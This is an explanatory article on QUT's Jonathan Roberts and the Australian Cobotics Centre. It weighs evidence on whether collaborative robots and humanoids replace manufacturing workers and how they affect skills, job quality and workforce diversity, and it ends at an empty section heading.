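# Jonathan Roberts on robots, jobs and collaborative robots in manufacturing

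## Jonathan Roberts, the Australian Cobotics Centre and collaborative robots

Jonathan Roberts is Professor in Robotics at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Brisbane and director of the Australian Cobotics Centre, a research and training body for collaborative robots (cobots), which share a workspace with people. Roberts believes cobots should support factory workers, not replace them. He has said little in public about jobs specifically, and much of what the Centre publishes about them is unsigned or by his colleagues. An unsigned post from September 2026, on the same page as the Centre's *E.P.I.C. Experiences* interviews, describes research into how robots can "support workers rather than replace them".

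How far to trust that view depends partly on what "cobot" means, since the word covers very different ways of dividing work, and partly on Roberts's relationship with the companies that buy the machines.

### From mining machines to manufacturing

Roberts trained as an aerospace engineer. According to the Australian Cobotics Centre's *Jonathan Roberts* profile, he graduated from the University of Southampton in 1991 and stayed until 1994 for a doctorate in computer vision. In 1995 he joined CSIRO, Australia's largest government research agency, where he worked on mining machinery: 3,500-tonne draglines (giant excavators), 30-tonne underground haul trucks and driverless vehicles that load explosives. Caterpillar commercialised navigation work by Roberts and his colleagues for semi-autonomous loaders, which scoop up ore underground and carry it away. He later led CSIRO's Autonomous Systems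 Laboratory as research director.

Roberts moved to QUT in 2014. The Australian Centre for Robotic Vision's *Jonathan Roberts* page gives his main interest as getting machines to operate autonomously in places that haven't been prepared for them, and credits him with co-founding the university's medical robotics team. This is a slightly unexpected background for an advocate of cobots. A driverless explosives loader is useful because it removes a person from the work, while a cobot is designed to work alongside that person.

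The link to manufacturing came through the Advanced Robotics for Manufacturing (ARM) Hub, which Roberts helped to set up, according to QUT's *Adoption of Collaborative Robotics*. QUT's *Our People* describes the Hub as an A$18 million initiative of 2019. QUT presented the Hub as a source of new jobs for Queenslanders when it reported contributions of A$7.71 million from the Queensland government and A$4 million from the university. Roberts became the Hub's technical director and appears still to hold the post, which QUT's *Professor Jonathan Roberts* page listed among his current roles in December 2026.

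### What makes a robot collaborative

An industrial robot is a programmable machine, usually an arm, that does factory work such as welding, lifting or painting. Traditional industrial robots are strong and fast and can't detect a person standing next to them, so factories put fences around them. A worker loads the parts, steps out and shuts the gate. If anyone opens the gate, the robot stops.

A cobot is a robot designed to work in the same space as people, often on the same task. In January 2026 the Australian Cobotics Centre summarised a trade article featuring its deputy director, Glenda Caldwell. According to the article, cobots have built-in safety sensors and can work alongside people without the usual barriers. Cobots are also easier for small manufacturers to install because they need less fencing.

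Some cobots stop when they sense a collision. Others track how far away people are, and Louis Fernandez, a doctoral researcher at the Australian Cobotics Centre, explains on its website how this distance is calculated. Software represents the robot's arm and the nearby person as solid shapes, then finds the two closest points, one on each shape. The distance between these points is how much room the robot has to move. A factory robot may need to repeat the calculation dozens of times a second so that it can change its path, slow down or stop as the gap closes.

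How much the person and the robot do together can still vary. A workshop that welds steel frames, for example, might take down the fence around its welding cell. In the loosest arrangement, the worker and the robot only share a space. The robot welds frames at one bench while the worker grinds finished ones at another, a few steps away, and the robot reacts to the worker only when the worker comes close.

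They might instead take turns on the same frame. The worker clamps the pieces and steps back, the robot welds the long seams, and the worker returns to inspect the welds and turn the frame over. In the closest form of collaboration, both work on the same part at once. The worker steers the torch by hand into an awkward corner while the robot arm carries the torch's weight and holds its angle steady. Glare and fumes make this hard in welding, and it is easier to picture in assembly or polishing.

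The same arm could serve in all three arrangements. Whether the work is collaborative depends on the whole installation (robot, tool, workpiece, layout and task), which engineers call a collaborative application.

The distinction matters for employment. A worker who steers the torch is still needed for every weld. If the worker and the robot only share a room, the robot does all the welding, and the worker keeps a job only if there is enough grinding or other work to do. A factory could therefore use a cobot exactly as the manufacturer intended and still need fewer welders. The Centre's own researchers have had doubts about the term, and one panel at their annual symposium was on the question "Should we call robots collaborative?" (Australian Cobotics Centre, 2025).

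Jasper Vermeulen, another of the Centre's doctoral researchers, has a different objection to the standard picture, in which a person supplies flexibility and judgement while a robot supplies precision and consistency. He argues on the Australian Cobotics Centre site that this leaves out most of the people involved, because someone has to configure the robot, train the operators, fix faults and rearrange the work when production changes. If he is right, counting only the people at the workbench will miss some of the work that a cobot creates and some that it removes.

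### The Centre and its partners

The Centre's formal name is the ARC Training Centre for Collaborative Robotics in Advanced Manufacturing. ARC is the Australian Research Council, the government body that funds much of the country's university research. The Council's *industrial transformation training centres* page explains that the scheme gives research students and postdoctoral researchers practical experience through industry placements. QUT won the grant in the 2020 round, and the Australian Cobotics Centre (2021) announced on 31 August 2021 that it was operating, with five years of funding.

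QUT leads the Centre, and its university partners are Swinburne University of Technology, the University of Technology Sydney and the Technical University of Dortmund in Germany. The industry partners QUT (2022) named were the medical-device maker Cook Medical, the steel producer InfraBuild, B&R Enclosures, the robotics firm IR4, the industry body Weld Australia and the ARM Hub. The battery company Vaulta joined in April 2025, according to the Australian Cobotics Centre's *News* page.

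QUT's *Training Centre for Collaborative Robotics in Advanced Manufacturing* sets out five research programs:

- Biomimic Cobots tries to give robots something like human perception and handling skills. In 2025 it demonstrated an AI system on a working InfraBuild production line that detects "shorts", steel bars below the proper length.
- Human-Robot Interaction designs robots that people can work with more easily. One of its tools is a "kinematic puppet", a jointed skeleton of plastic pipe and 3D-printed parts that designers move by hand to try out a robot's motions cheaply.
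- Designing Socio-technical Robotic Systems looks at the production systems, products and spaces around the robot. Its researchers have also studied how surgical teams work with Mako, a robotic system for joint surgery.
- Quality Assurance and Compliance develops tools to record and check each stage of production. A welding project at Swinburne uses live sensing to adjust the weld and reduce defects.
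- Human-Robot Workforce studies the effect of robots on skills, jobs, workers and workplaces. QUT's *The human robot workforce* adds the diversity of the workforce to that list.

Only the workforce program is mainly about employment, and Roberts belongs to a different program, Biomimic Cobots. His colleagues therefore do most of the Centre's research on jobs, and several of them come from industrial relations and management rather than engineering.

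The grant was A$4,879,415, according to Research Data Australia's *Industrial Transformation Training Centres*, an entry in a public catalogue of research grants. The Australian Research Council's *‘Collaborative robots’ working with employees* (2022) lists a further A$2.73 million in funding from the universities and partner organisations, plus A$6.8 million in kind, which usually means staff time, equipment and facilities. The total is about A$14.4 million, roughly a third of it from the government grant.

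Neither the Council's launch notice nor the grant records give the number of people the money has trained. According to Deakin University's *Internal deadlines* page, which guides applicants to the scheme, each training centre should fund at least ten research students and one postdoctoral fellow, but this guidance comes from a later funding round. The Cobotics Centre had at least five postdoctoral researchers at the end of 2025, one presenting for each program.

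### After August 2026

The five years have now ended, although the official records differ on the date. Research Data Australia gives the end of the grant as 31 August 2026. GrantConnect, the government's register of awards, gave it as 30 June 2026 in the October 2021 version of *ARC Training Centre for Collaborative Robotics in Advanced Manufacturing* (2021). Research Data Australia still showed no extension in June 2026, and the Centre had written in December 2025 that 2026 "marks the final year".

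In late November 2026, however, the Australian Cobotics Centre's home page still described its research in the present tense, carried news up to 6 November and mentioned neither closure nor renewal. Posts from earlier in the year give mixed evidence about whether the centre will continue. It congratulated doctoral students on reaching their final milestones, but in March it also welcomed a new one, on a joint project with CSIRO, whose degree would ordinarily run well beyond the grant. The main grant probably ended on schedule, with staff and students now finishing what they began. It is unclear who is paying for this work or how long it will last.

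### What the Centre was for

In July 2020, a year before the Centre opened, Roberts said in QUT's *Training centre to focus on human-robot interaction* (2020) that it would teach researchers, engineers, designers and manufacturing leaders how to make factories safer and more efficient, check quality better and improve "workforce readiness". This was meant to help Australian manufacturers move into more promising markets, compete globally and "attract and retain a digitally-capable workforce for the future". He added that better manufacturing processes would lower production costs and raise productivity.

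In this statement, Roberts mentioned workers as people whom factories should keep safe, prepare for new technology and retain, but he made no promise about the number of jobs. With lower production costs, a factory might, for example, win more orders and hire more people, or it might make the same goods with fewer workers.

The wording is also weak evidence of personal conviction, because most of it matches the official description of the grant almost phrase for phrase. QUT had made this argument to a funding scheme for industrial competitiveness, and might have emphasised something else if it had applied to a different scheme.

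Running the Centre gives Roberts knowledge that few outside commentators have. His teams have worked on live production lines and inside medical-device and steel companies, and have seen what stops manufacturers from using a cobot after buying one. Running it also gives him an interest in seeing cobots adopted, because the Centre exists to increase their use. QUT describes his work as helping industry overcome the barriers to adoption. The ARM Hub, where he is technical director, is one of the Centre's industry partners.

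Partners also pay to take part. The Australian Cobotics Centre's *Industrial transformation Training Centre in Collaborative Robotics* (2022), a brochure for prospective members, listed three levels of membership, costing from A$10,000–15,000 to A$80,000–90,000 a year. At the highest level, a company could expect three doctoral projects on topics related to its business and up to 80% of a postdoctoral researcher's time.

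Arrangements like this are common in applied research and do not make the findings wrong. But reassuring statements about jobs from Roberts or the Centre need support from people with less at stake, and their awkward findings deserve somewhat more credit than usual. The brochure shows why some caution is needed. In it, the Centre told prospective partners that cobots would make manufacturing jobs safer and more skilled and would benefit the economy "through the growth of jobs and exports". The Centre had been open for only about nine months, so its workforce program had hardly had time to test these claims.

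## Do collaborative robots replace workers?

Roberts has said little about employment, and mostly while discussing other subjects, such as surgery or welding. His remarks still suggest an argument that cobots need not put workers out of a job. The evidence supports some parts of that argument much better than others.

### What Roberts has said

The earliest known example is a lecture by Roberts on the future of work and medical robotics. Siegel (2015) shared it on the news site Robohub in *QUT’s Jonathan Roberts lectures on future of work and realword medical robotics*, but did not summarise Roberts’s conclusions.

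A year later The New Daily (2016), an Australian news site, included surgeons in an article on occupations vulnerable to automation. Roberts told the site there was a "real possibility" that the use of robots in surgery would spread. The article then listed some benefits for surgeons, including shorter training and longer working lives, and suggested that robots might eventually replace them. That last prediction is not in quotation marks, so it may be the journalist's.

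In November 2021 Roberts was a guest on the podcast "Let's talk robotics". The Australian Cobotics Centre (2021) summed up the episode by claiming that "everyone is a winner" if companies use cobots in the right way. It said that workers would then gain more interesting skills, the company would become more efficient and the technology firms would keep growing. The wording is the Centre's, and its summary does not show that Roberts used the phrase.

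Roberts's own words are more careful. In *Leadership in factory automation*, a trade article from the following month, he wrote that small manufacturers seem to be hoping for a robot that "complements the experience and expertise of their staff". He said they were considering robots because of labour shortages, safety and the need for efficiency. After visiting welding businesses in 2022, he said that cobots could "potentially" make welders' jobs "easier and better", according to Australian Welding's *Australian Cobotics Centre* (2022).

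Since then Roberts has turned to humanoids, robots shaped roughly like people. In May 2026 he told QUT (2026) that he wanted people to think about how humanoids "should and should not be used". He and Marc Portus of QUT Sport also wrote an article on robots in sport. According to the Australian Cobotics Centre's *ICRA 2026 in review*, they argued that the real opportunity was to improve athletes' training and to understand human performance better.

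In all of these remarks, Roberts describes what robots might do for people who already have work. As in 2020, he makes no promise about the number of jobs.

### The argument behind the remarks

Roberts has not laid this out as a formal argument. A reconstruction from his statements and the Centre's would run as follows:

1. Cobots take over tasks, not whole jobs.
2. Those tasks are dirty, dangerous or repetitive, and manufacturers struggle to find people to do them.
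3. Cobots raise productivity, which keeps manufacturers competitive and able to employ people.

Workers therefore need not lose when a cobot arrives.

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the robot industry's global association, makes almost the same case as Roberts in a 2026 position paper on employment. According to FoodProcessing's *Top 6 impacts of robots, revealed in IFR position paper*, the federation argues that robots typically replace tasks rather than occupations, relieve people of unpleasant work, ease labour shortages and make companies more competitive. It also wants governments to adopt national robotics strategies. The federation represents companies that sell robots, so its agreement with Roberts adds little independent support.

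The paper uses a helpful distinction from academic economics. Robots cause displacement when they do work that people were paid to do. They also have a productivity effect, because cheaper production can raise sales and therefore demand for people to do the remaining tasks. A reinstatement effect occurs when new tasks appear for people, such as programming the robot. Total employment depends on the relative size of these effects, which can differ between factories and countries.

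### Ten welders and a cobot

Suppose ten welders do all the work in a shop, each working 40 hours a week, for a total of 400 hours. A cobot takes over 40% of those hours. The job of welder still exists, since someone has to clamp the parts, weld the awkward corners and inspect the result. But only 240 hours of human work remain, enough for six people, so the shop needs four fewer welders if it makes the same amount as before.

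To keep all ten busy, the shop has to sell more. Each frame now takes 60% as much human labour as it used to, so output must rise to 1/0.6 times its old level, an increase of 67%. More generally, if a cobot takes a share *s* of the hours, output has to grow by *s*/(1 − *s*) to keep everyone employed. The required growth rises steeply, from 25% when the cobot takes 20% of the hours to 150% when it takes 60%.

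The calculation leaves out the work the cobot creates. TWI's *Will welding be replaced by robots* notes that in some robotic welding systems a person still loads and unloads the parts. If loading, programming and repairs added 40 hours a week, the shop would need seven people at its old level of output, and 43% growth in output would be enough to keep ten. But some of those hours might go to a technician instead of a welder.

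Most cobots therefore replace tasks and not jobs, but this does little to guarantee that workers keep their jobs. The tasks taken over from the ten welders still amount to four jobs' worth of pay. The employer could spread the reduction across all ten and give them other work, such as maintenance or new products, or it could dismiss four of them. The cobot's design does not determine which of these happens.

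### When the shop can't find welders

The result changes if the shop starts with six welders and four vacancies. The six can do only 240 of the 400 hours of work available. The same cobot does the other 160, so output rises by 67% and all six welders stay. Nobody is displaced, provided that the four jobs would have stayed empty.

Australian Welding describes a small case of this kind. An engineer from the ARM Hub and the lead welder at MetalTech Industries, a Brisbane manufacturer, improved the firm's cobot program and the jig that holds its parts. The cobot could then weld small batches of brackets, which the company couldn't do before. The welder's knowledge was essential. However, this is a success story from one of the Centre's own partners, and it gives no employment figures.

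A survey of Weld Australia members provides broader evidence that Australian manufacturers have trouble hiring. The Centre conducted it in early 2022 and received 41 responses. Respondents' main workforce difficulty was finding and recruiting skilled workers, and they identified welding as the most critical role. They also named tasks that cobots might help with, including grinding, overhead welding and heavy lifting, though only two respondents had cobots. The survey was small, and businesses with hiring problems may have been more likely to answer.

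In July 2025 the Australian Cobotics Centre (2025) reported more than 15,000 unfilled positions across the manufacturing sector, with vacancy rates 44% higher than before the pandemic.

Melinda Laundon, a researcher in the Centre's workforce program, interviewed 23 senior people from government, industry bodies, unions and education providers. They attributed the shortage to pay that had not kept up with construction and transport, rigid shifts and too little training. Some workers also feared that automation might remove jobs. Part of the shortage may therefore exist only at the wages manufacturers currently offer. Manufacturers could respond by paying more, but cobots may reduce the pressure to do so. Cobots could also worsen the shortage if they make people think the trade has no future.

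A robot can also stay after the labour shortage ends. If the shop would have filled its four vacancies a year later, perhaps with apprentices, the people it would have hired have lost work to the cobot even though the shop dismissed nobody. This displacement is easy to miss because they were never on the payroll.

Roberts's argument is strongest when he presents cobots as a response to labour shortages. It applies best to jobs that have stayed vacant for a long time despite decent pay, and a general claim that manufacturers are short of staff doesn't show that a particular vacancy is one of these.

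### Does output grow enough to save the jobs?

When QUT won the grant in 2020, Roberts argued that better processes lower costs and help Australian manufacturers compete globally. Economists have tested a similar claim with data on industrial robots.

In the best-known study, *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that one additional robot per thousand workers reduced the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. They compared local labour markets across the United States between 1990 and 2007, estimating each area's exposure to robots from its mix of industries and the spread of robots in those industries. Because a local boom or slump might itself affect how many robots companies buy, they used robot adoption in European countries to isolate the effect of the technology.

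Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues, in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), applied a similar method to Germany and reached a different result. Robots reduced manufacturing employment, but new jobs in services fully offset the loss. Existing manufacturing workers often stayed with their employers and took on new tasks. The losses fell mainly on young people entering the labour market, who found fewer manufacturing jobs.

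The German findings are close to what Roberts hopes for, at least for existing staff, but they also confirm the worry about apprentices. Many of the new jobs were outside the factory, so the findings are less reassuring to a manufacturing advocate than to a government concerned with total employment.

Studies of individual companies are more favourable to robots. In *Robots and Firms* (2021), Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka followed Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. Companies that adopted robots raised output by 20–25% within four years and employment by about 10%. Employment grew even though output rose by far less than the 67% in the welding example. By a rough calculation, labour per unit of output fell by only about a tenth, so the Spanish robots probably took over much less of the work than the imaginary cobot did.

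However, the companies that did not adopt robots lost jobs. In *Competing with Robots* (2020), Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Restrepo found the same pattern in France. Of the 55,390 firms in their sample, 598 adopted robots between 2010 and 2015. The adopters expanded, but mostly at the expense of their competitors, and employment across the industry tended to fall as adoption rose.

A company can thus be right that its robots protected its own workers while the industry as a whole employs fewer people. The effect on Australian jobs depends largely on where the competitors are. Australia gains work if a Brisbane fabricator wins an order that would have gone to an overseas factory, but the work mostly moves within Australia if the order would have gone to a workshop in the next suburb. Roberts has global competition in mind, which is the more favourable case.

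*The Robotics and Automation Advantage*, a report that QUT has publicised, makes this case for all of Queensland. It concludes that faster adoption would bring larger benefits and less job dislocation, partly because companies that had left the state could bring work back. That is plausible if rivals elsewhere are automating anyway. But these are potential benefits, not measured effects on workers, and QUT has invested heavily in robotics.

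### From industrial robots to cobots

All four economic studies concern industrial robots, and their data end by 2016, when cobots were still fairly new. Roberts says that Baxter, one of the earliest robots designed for small manufacturers, was first sold in 2011 and was not a major commercial success.

Cobots may displace fewer people per machine than industrial robots, which spread first in large plants that make the same thing repeatedly, especially car factories. Small and medium-sized businesses make up 98% of Australian manufacturers, and many produce small batches of varied products. A cobot in such a workshop may stand idle while someone sets it up for the next job. Roberts acknowledged in 2021 that companies had still not widely adopted cobots for work that required moving or substantially reconfiguring them during production.

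There are also reasons to expect a similar or larger effect. Cobots are cheaper and need less floor space, so they can bring automation to workplaces that could never justify a fenced robot. Flinders University lists picking and placing items, stacking pallets and loading machines among the repetitive tasks for which cobots are valuable, and conventional robots do all of these too. A cobot that stacks pallets near a person saves about as much labour as a fenced robot working at the same speed.

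The older studies are therefore a reasonable guide to the possible effects of cobots but a poor guide to the size of those effects. To estimate that reliably, researchers would need to follow similar workshops with and without cobots for several years, and count reduced hiring as well as dismissals.

### Humanoids and the rest of the job

The claim that robots take over tasks rather than whole jobs was easiest to defend when each robot did one thing. A humanoid robot is meant to do many things, in places and with tools made for people.

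In 2023, this looked a long way off to Roberts. In an article for The Conversation about whether a self-repairing robot could live forever, he wrote that computer-based AI was advancing at an unprecedented pace, but that the rate of advancement in robotics "is slow". He added that ultra-reliable hardware is extremely difficult to engineer, particularly in complex systems.

Since then humanoids have improved quickly, at least in how they move. Bourahmoune (2026) recounts in *The Humanoid Moment* that one ran a half-marathon in Beijing in April 2026 in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than any human has. But progress has been uneven. QUT's own humanoid, the 130 cm QUTie, took just over an hour to run five kilometres and slowed down whenever its motors got hot.

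Humanoids have also started work in factories and warehouses. Alan Burden, a colleague of Roberts at the Australian Cobotics Centre, reviewed the main examples in 2026. At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, robots from the start-up Figure AI began by loading sheet metal. A newer model switches between sorting parts, putting them in sequence and pulling carts. In a warehouse run by the logistics company GXO, a robot called Digit has moved more than 100,000 plastic crates. These accounts come from the robots' manufacturers, which have an incentive to publicise their successes, and most of the work is moving things. Ars Technica's *The skeptic’s guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026) warns of a significant gap between demonstrations and proof that the same robots can do such tasks reliably and repeatedly.

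Roberts's remark now looks too pessimistic about movement and the arrival of humanoids in workplaces, but his point about reliability holds up better. A factory needs a robot that can repeat a task thousands of times without a fault, and a race or dance routine is weak evidence that it can.

Software may spread new skills among robots faster. Burden describes a demonstration by Physical Intelligence, a robotics AI company, in which a robot folded laundry using data collected with a different robot, though it had never seen the task performed. If this works reliably in industry, a company could teach one robot a task and copy the skill to others, so robots could displace workers faster than they did when engineers had to program each installation separately.

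However, robots without legs can also take over more of a job. Roberts co-authored research on robotic grinding led by the doctoral researcher Zongyuan Zhang. Experienced machinists can judge their work by its sound, and Zhang's system imitates this with an inexpensive microphone attached to the tool. A neural network estimates the grinding force from the vibrations, and the robot adjusts its pressure. The force sensors normally used for this can cost more than US$4,400. According to the Australian Cobotics Centre, the new system ground four times more consistently than conventional force-based control in trials on hardened stainless steel. The centre says manufacturers want robotic grinding partly because of rising labour costs and worker shortages.

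Grinding is hard, unpleasant work, and many workers would be glad to give it up. It might also be what keeps a welder employed after a cobot takes over the routine welding. Suppose that the ten welders spend 40% of their hours on routine welding, 25% on grinding, 20% on carrying and loading, and 15% on everything else, such as inspection. These shares are invented, but they show how the effects add up:

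| Tasks machines take over | Share of hours | Welders needed at the same output | Extra output needed to keep all ten |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Routine welding | 40% | 6 | 67% |
| Welding and grinding | 65% | 3.5 | 186% |
| Welding, grinding and carrying | 85% | 1.5 | 567% |

At every stage the machines have taken over only some of the welder's tasks, so part of the job remains. But few workshops could expect to sell more than six times as much as before.

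Roberts's colleagues differ somewhat on where this leads. Burden expects humanoids to fill the gaps between specialised robots, and thinks job roles will change or merge more often than they disappear. He cites Hyundai's plan to give physically demanding and dangerous tasks to its Atlas humanoids while people train and oversee them. The effect on employment would then depend heavily on how many robots one person can oversee.

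Bourahmoune, who works in the Centre's quality assurance program, is more worried. She observes that companies mainly see the human form as a way to fit robots into existing workplaces, keeping the same floor plan and tools and redesigning little of the work. She fears that they may therefore neglect the question of whether humanoids should replace people or help them. A company that buys a robot because it fits into a worker's place without other changes has an obvious reason to replace the worker with it.

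## How cobots change skills, job quality and access to work

A cobot may greatly change the work of someone who keeps their job, but employment figures don't show this. Job quality means how good a job is for the person doing it, including pay, security, safety, skill and control over the work. A cobot can improve some of these and make others worse.

### One cobot, two jobs

Suppose a workshop buys a cobot to weld brackets and keeps the welder who used to make them. The welder decides which brackets suit the cobot, programs each new seam by guiding the arm along it, inspects the results and finishes the awkward corners by hand. If a weld comes out badly, the welder works out why and changes the program.

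A workshop down the road buys the same cobot, but an engineer writes the programs. The worker loads parts into one jig while the cobot welds at another. If each bracket takes 90 seconds, the worker has to load 40 an hour, or 300 in a seven-and-a-half-hour shift. The engineer can raise that to 360 by cutting the cycle to 75 seconds, without speaking to the worker.

Neither workshop has dismissed anyone. But the welder who programs has gained a skill on top of welding, while the loader has lost most of the welding work. The employer could later fill the loader's job more cheaply with someone who has never welded.

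A cobot can make a task less physically demanding without making it a good job. Flinders University's *From Co-existence to Collaboration* describes a trial in which people applied glue in a simulated shipbuilding task, both by hand and with a cobot they had taught by guiding its arm. With the cobot, the work took little more than half as long and caused less physical strain, stress and frustration, though it used more glue. The researchers still concluded that doing such a simple task for long periods is not good job design, with or without a cobot.

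They wanted manufacturers to give workers varied skills to use, a recognisable piece of work to complete, a sense that the work matters, some autonomy and feedback on their performance. These are the five characteristics in the job design model that psychologists Richard Hackman and Greg Oldham developed in the 1970s, and the loader's job does badly on most of them.

### Workers as experts

The Australian Cobotics Centre's main answer to this problem is worker participation, which means giving the people who do a job a say in choosing and designing the technology they will use. In its summary of the 2021 podcast that promised gains for everybody, the Centre credits both Roberts and the host, Nicci Rossouw, with the line "It's easy to buy a robot, but what do you do with it?" The Centre then argues that companies should include workers in the design because they are "the experts in their job".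 For example, a worker might point out a repetitive movement that causes pain, which the cobot could then take over.

This is a good argument for asking workers what they know, but the post doesn't cover whether they should also be able to reject a design they dislike.

Interviewees gave similar advice in Melinda Laundon's 23 interviews, which also covered labour shortages. According to the Australian Cobotics Centre (2025), they thought manufacturers needed to raise hourly pay but that higher pay would not be enough. They also wanted training in robotics and programming, cobots that take over the most unpleasant tasks, and a role for operators in redesigning the work. Their answers indicate what informed people think would improve factory jobs, but the study did not measure whether jobs improved after a cobot arrived.

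### What companies do with cobots

The most awkward finding for the Centre, from its own workforce program, is that cobots mostly substituted for people in individual tasks instead of collaborating with them. The doctoral researcher Nisar Ahmed Channa and two senior colleagues studied how people talk about cobots in news articles, blogs, videos and interviews with pioneers of the technology. They identified six common themes (efficiency, skills, safety, wellbeing, resilience and change management) and compared them with existing studies of manufacturers that had adopted cobots. They concluded that the dominant story was "simple automation" by companies that wanted efficiency (Channa, Hearn and Casali, 2025, *When socio-technical imaginaries meet the reality of adoption*).

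The Australian Cobotics Centre (2025) announced the paper as an investigation of "real-world adoption processes". That overstates its scope, since the authors compared commentary with other people's studies and did no factory fieldwork. Still, independent research in Europe is consistent with its findings.

Callari, Curzi and Lohse drew on 39 interviews from 2024 and a two-hour visit to a car plant for *Realising human-robot collaboration in manufacturing?*. They found that companies typically began with a "remove-replace" strategy, in which a cobot took over a known task from a person. This could benefit the worker, as when one manufacturer's first robot took over dipping parts into molten solder, which operators had done by hand.

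Companies with more experience often moved towards having people and cobots depend more on each other. They then needed operators who understood both the robot and the manufacturing process, and could notice when a small change in one affected the other. Callari and colleagues argue that automation increased these companies' need for skilled people. If so, some loaders' jobs may become more like the programming welder's job over time. But most interviewees were engineers, managers or academics, and only one was a union official, so the study is better evidence of what companies intend than of how the work feels.

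Australian evidence suggests that many operators do not yet program the cobots they work with. For *Beyond Technology*, Tomidei, Sick and colleagues interviewed 22 people, including cobot suppliers, users and safety assessors, between October 2021 and March 2022. A supplier told them that senior staff usually did the programming in manufacturing, while operators only switched the cobots on at the start of a shift and off at the end. Some of the researchers belong to the Cobotics Centre.

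Operators told Tomidei and colleagues that they enjoyed adapting a cobot's program to their own way of working. However, one said the cobot had made the work less dangerous but programming it for different tasks was repetitive and tedious. Programming therefore does not necessarily improve a job, particularly if it means entering much the same instructions for every small batch. The researchers also noticed that most interviewees were excited about new skills and gave little thought to the craft knowledge workers might lose.

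Some workers resist more directly. A cobot integrator, who installs the machines, said it was relatively common to hear of operators sabotaging them, for instance by deleting lines of code so that the arm crashed into something. This is one person's impression. The integrator thought only new factories would avoid the problem, because a cobot there would not disrupt anyone's existing role.

### Pace and monitoring

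The best evidence on work pace concerns older industrial robots. In *Does Robotization Affect Job Quality?* (2023), José-Ignacio Antón, Enrique Fernández-Macías and Rudolf Winter-Ebmer combined robot statistics with surveys of European workers from 1995 to 2005. They found that robots made work more intense, but found no notable effect on physical conditions or on workers' skills and discretion. This supports concerns about pace much more than concerns about deskilling.

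Milena Nikolova, Femke Cnossen and Boris Nikolaev, in *Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination* (2024), studied workers in 20 European countries. In industries that adopted more robots, people found their work less meaningful and had less autonomy, though they did not feel less competent. The loss of autonomy was concentrated among workers with repetitive and monotonous tasks. Advocates usually want cobots to take over these tasks, so the effect on these workers depends heavily on what they do instead.

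Neither study separates cobots from other robots. A cobot that waits for a person might put less pressure on them than a conventional production line, but it might add pressure in small workshops where people used to set their own pace. Callari and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that workers may become stressed or burnt out if they have to keep up with a robot, but they say there is still little evidence about the psychological effects on the factory floor.

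Monitoring is a risk because a robot that responds to people has to collect information about them. At the Centre's 2024 research showcase, doctoral researcher Yuan Liu demonstrated a system that uses a webcam to track a person's posture, movements and gestures in real time. According to the Australian Cobotics Centre's *2024 Industry Symposium and Cobot mini-Expo* (2024), it is meant to support human-centred design. But a supervisor could use the same kind of recording to see how often somebody pauses. Callari and colleagues warn that workers may experience excessive or unclear data collection as surveillance, and that their consent to it may be illusory. It is not known how many manufacturers use cobot data in this way.

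### Training for which job?

Jacqueline Greentree, a doctoral researcher in the workforce program, studies how vocational colleges prepare people for advanced manufacturing. *How Vocational Education and Training (VET) looks to meet the skills needs* organises her findings around readiness, adaptation and collaboration. Some students need help with mathematics, literacy or digital skills before starting technical training. Teachers may not know the new machines, and public colleges often can't afford them.

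Colleges are also slow to change what they teach, because industry groups and other interested parties disagree about revisions to the national training packages, which set out the content of qualifications. Many colleges have turned to microcredentials, short courses on a specific skill that they can develop quickly. Companies sometimes lend colleges equipment. New "higher apprenticeships" combine a trade qualification with a degree. According to the Australian Cobotics Centre, TAFE Queensland, the state's public training provider, became one of the Centre's partners in March 2024 and opened a robotics and manufacturing centre in June 2025.

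Microcredentials suit small manufacturers, which can't easily spare someone for a long course. But these credentials can fall outside formal qualifications, so a worker may find it harder to use one to get higher pay or a job elsewhere.

The Centre's hopes for skills are also in some tension with its case for buying cobots. An article on its website recommends cobots to small businesses partly because employees need "minimal training" and can program one by dragging blocks on a screen. This lets more workers program cobots, but a skill that almost anyone can learn in a day gives them little bargaining power. In practice, training is often brief. Tomidei and colleagues heard of inductions lasting from a few hours to a few days, and of operators who never learned how to fix faults safely.

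Programming skills are probably worth more to a worker who also has a trade. Researchers from the Centre studied two Queensland manufacturers, B&R Enclosures and Watkins Steel, for the state agency Jobs Queensland. They reported in *Advancing manufacturing* that the workers most in demand combined formal qualifications, such as engineering, with craft skills, such as welding. They also found that continued investment in training let companies move people into new roles when automation changed their jobs. The sample is small and favourable, since it covers only two companies and one of them is a Centre partner.

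### Roberts on a more inclusive workforce

In July 2023 Roberts spoke on a panel about inclusion, technology and work at a QUT symposium on disability. According to a post by the Australian Cobotics Centre (2023), he shared observations from the centre's research showing that cobots "will enable the current largely homogenous workforce to be more inclusive of everyone". The post paraphrases Roberts, so the word "will" may not be his, and it cites no study or figures.

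Cobots could plausibly open manufacturing jobs to more people. If a cobot does the heavy lifting, a manufacturer has less reason to prefer physically strong applicants, and an experienced welder with a bad back might be able to keep working. But the Centre's researchers had very little evidence of this at the time. In the Queensland report, which the Australian Cobotics Centre (2023) had helped to launch that February, they observed that diversity seemed to be growing largely "organically". Companies had few formal strategies for increasing it, and research on what kept people out was limited.

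The Centre has since produced better data. Hettiarachchi, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *The complex diversity in Australian manufacturing*, used census figures from 2006 to 2021 to compare gender, age, ethnicity, disability and education across different parts of the industry. They found differences large enough to reject a single diversity strategy for all manufacturers. "Largely homogenous" is therefore too simple a description of the workforce, though it may fit some parts of the industry well.

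In a related article, Hettiarachchi, Laundon and colleagues (2026) explain that women in manufacturing often work in administration and hold few of the technical and operational jobs on the production floor. Physical strength can't fully explain this, and they also point to promotion, training, job design and workplace culture. The researchers think cobots could help make manufacturing work more attractive if companies design jobs and training with gender equity in mind. They warn that new technology may otherwise reproduce existing inequalities.

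This claim is more conditional than the one the Centre attributed to Roberts, and better supported. But the census can't show whether cobots have brought anyone into manufacturing. To find out, researchers would need to compare recruitment and promotion at similar companies with and without cobots.

They would also need to look at which jobs the newcomers get. Some of the people Callari and colleagues interviewed, including the union official, feared that employers would leave repetitive, low-value work to less skilled or vulnerable workers. A factory could then become more diverse by hiring newcomers mainly as loaders.

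### When the employer has the final say

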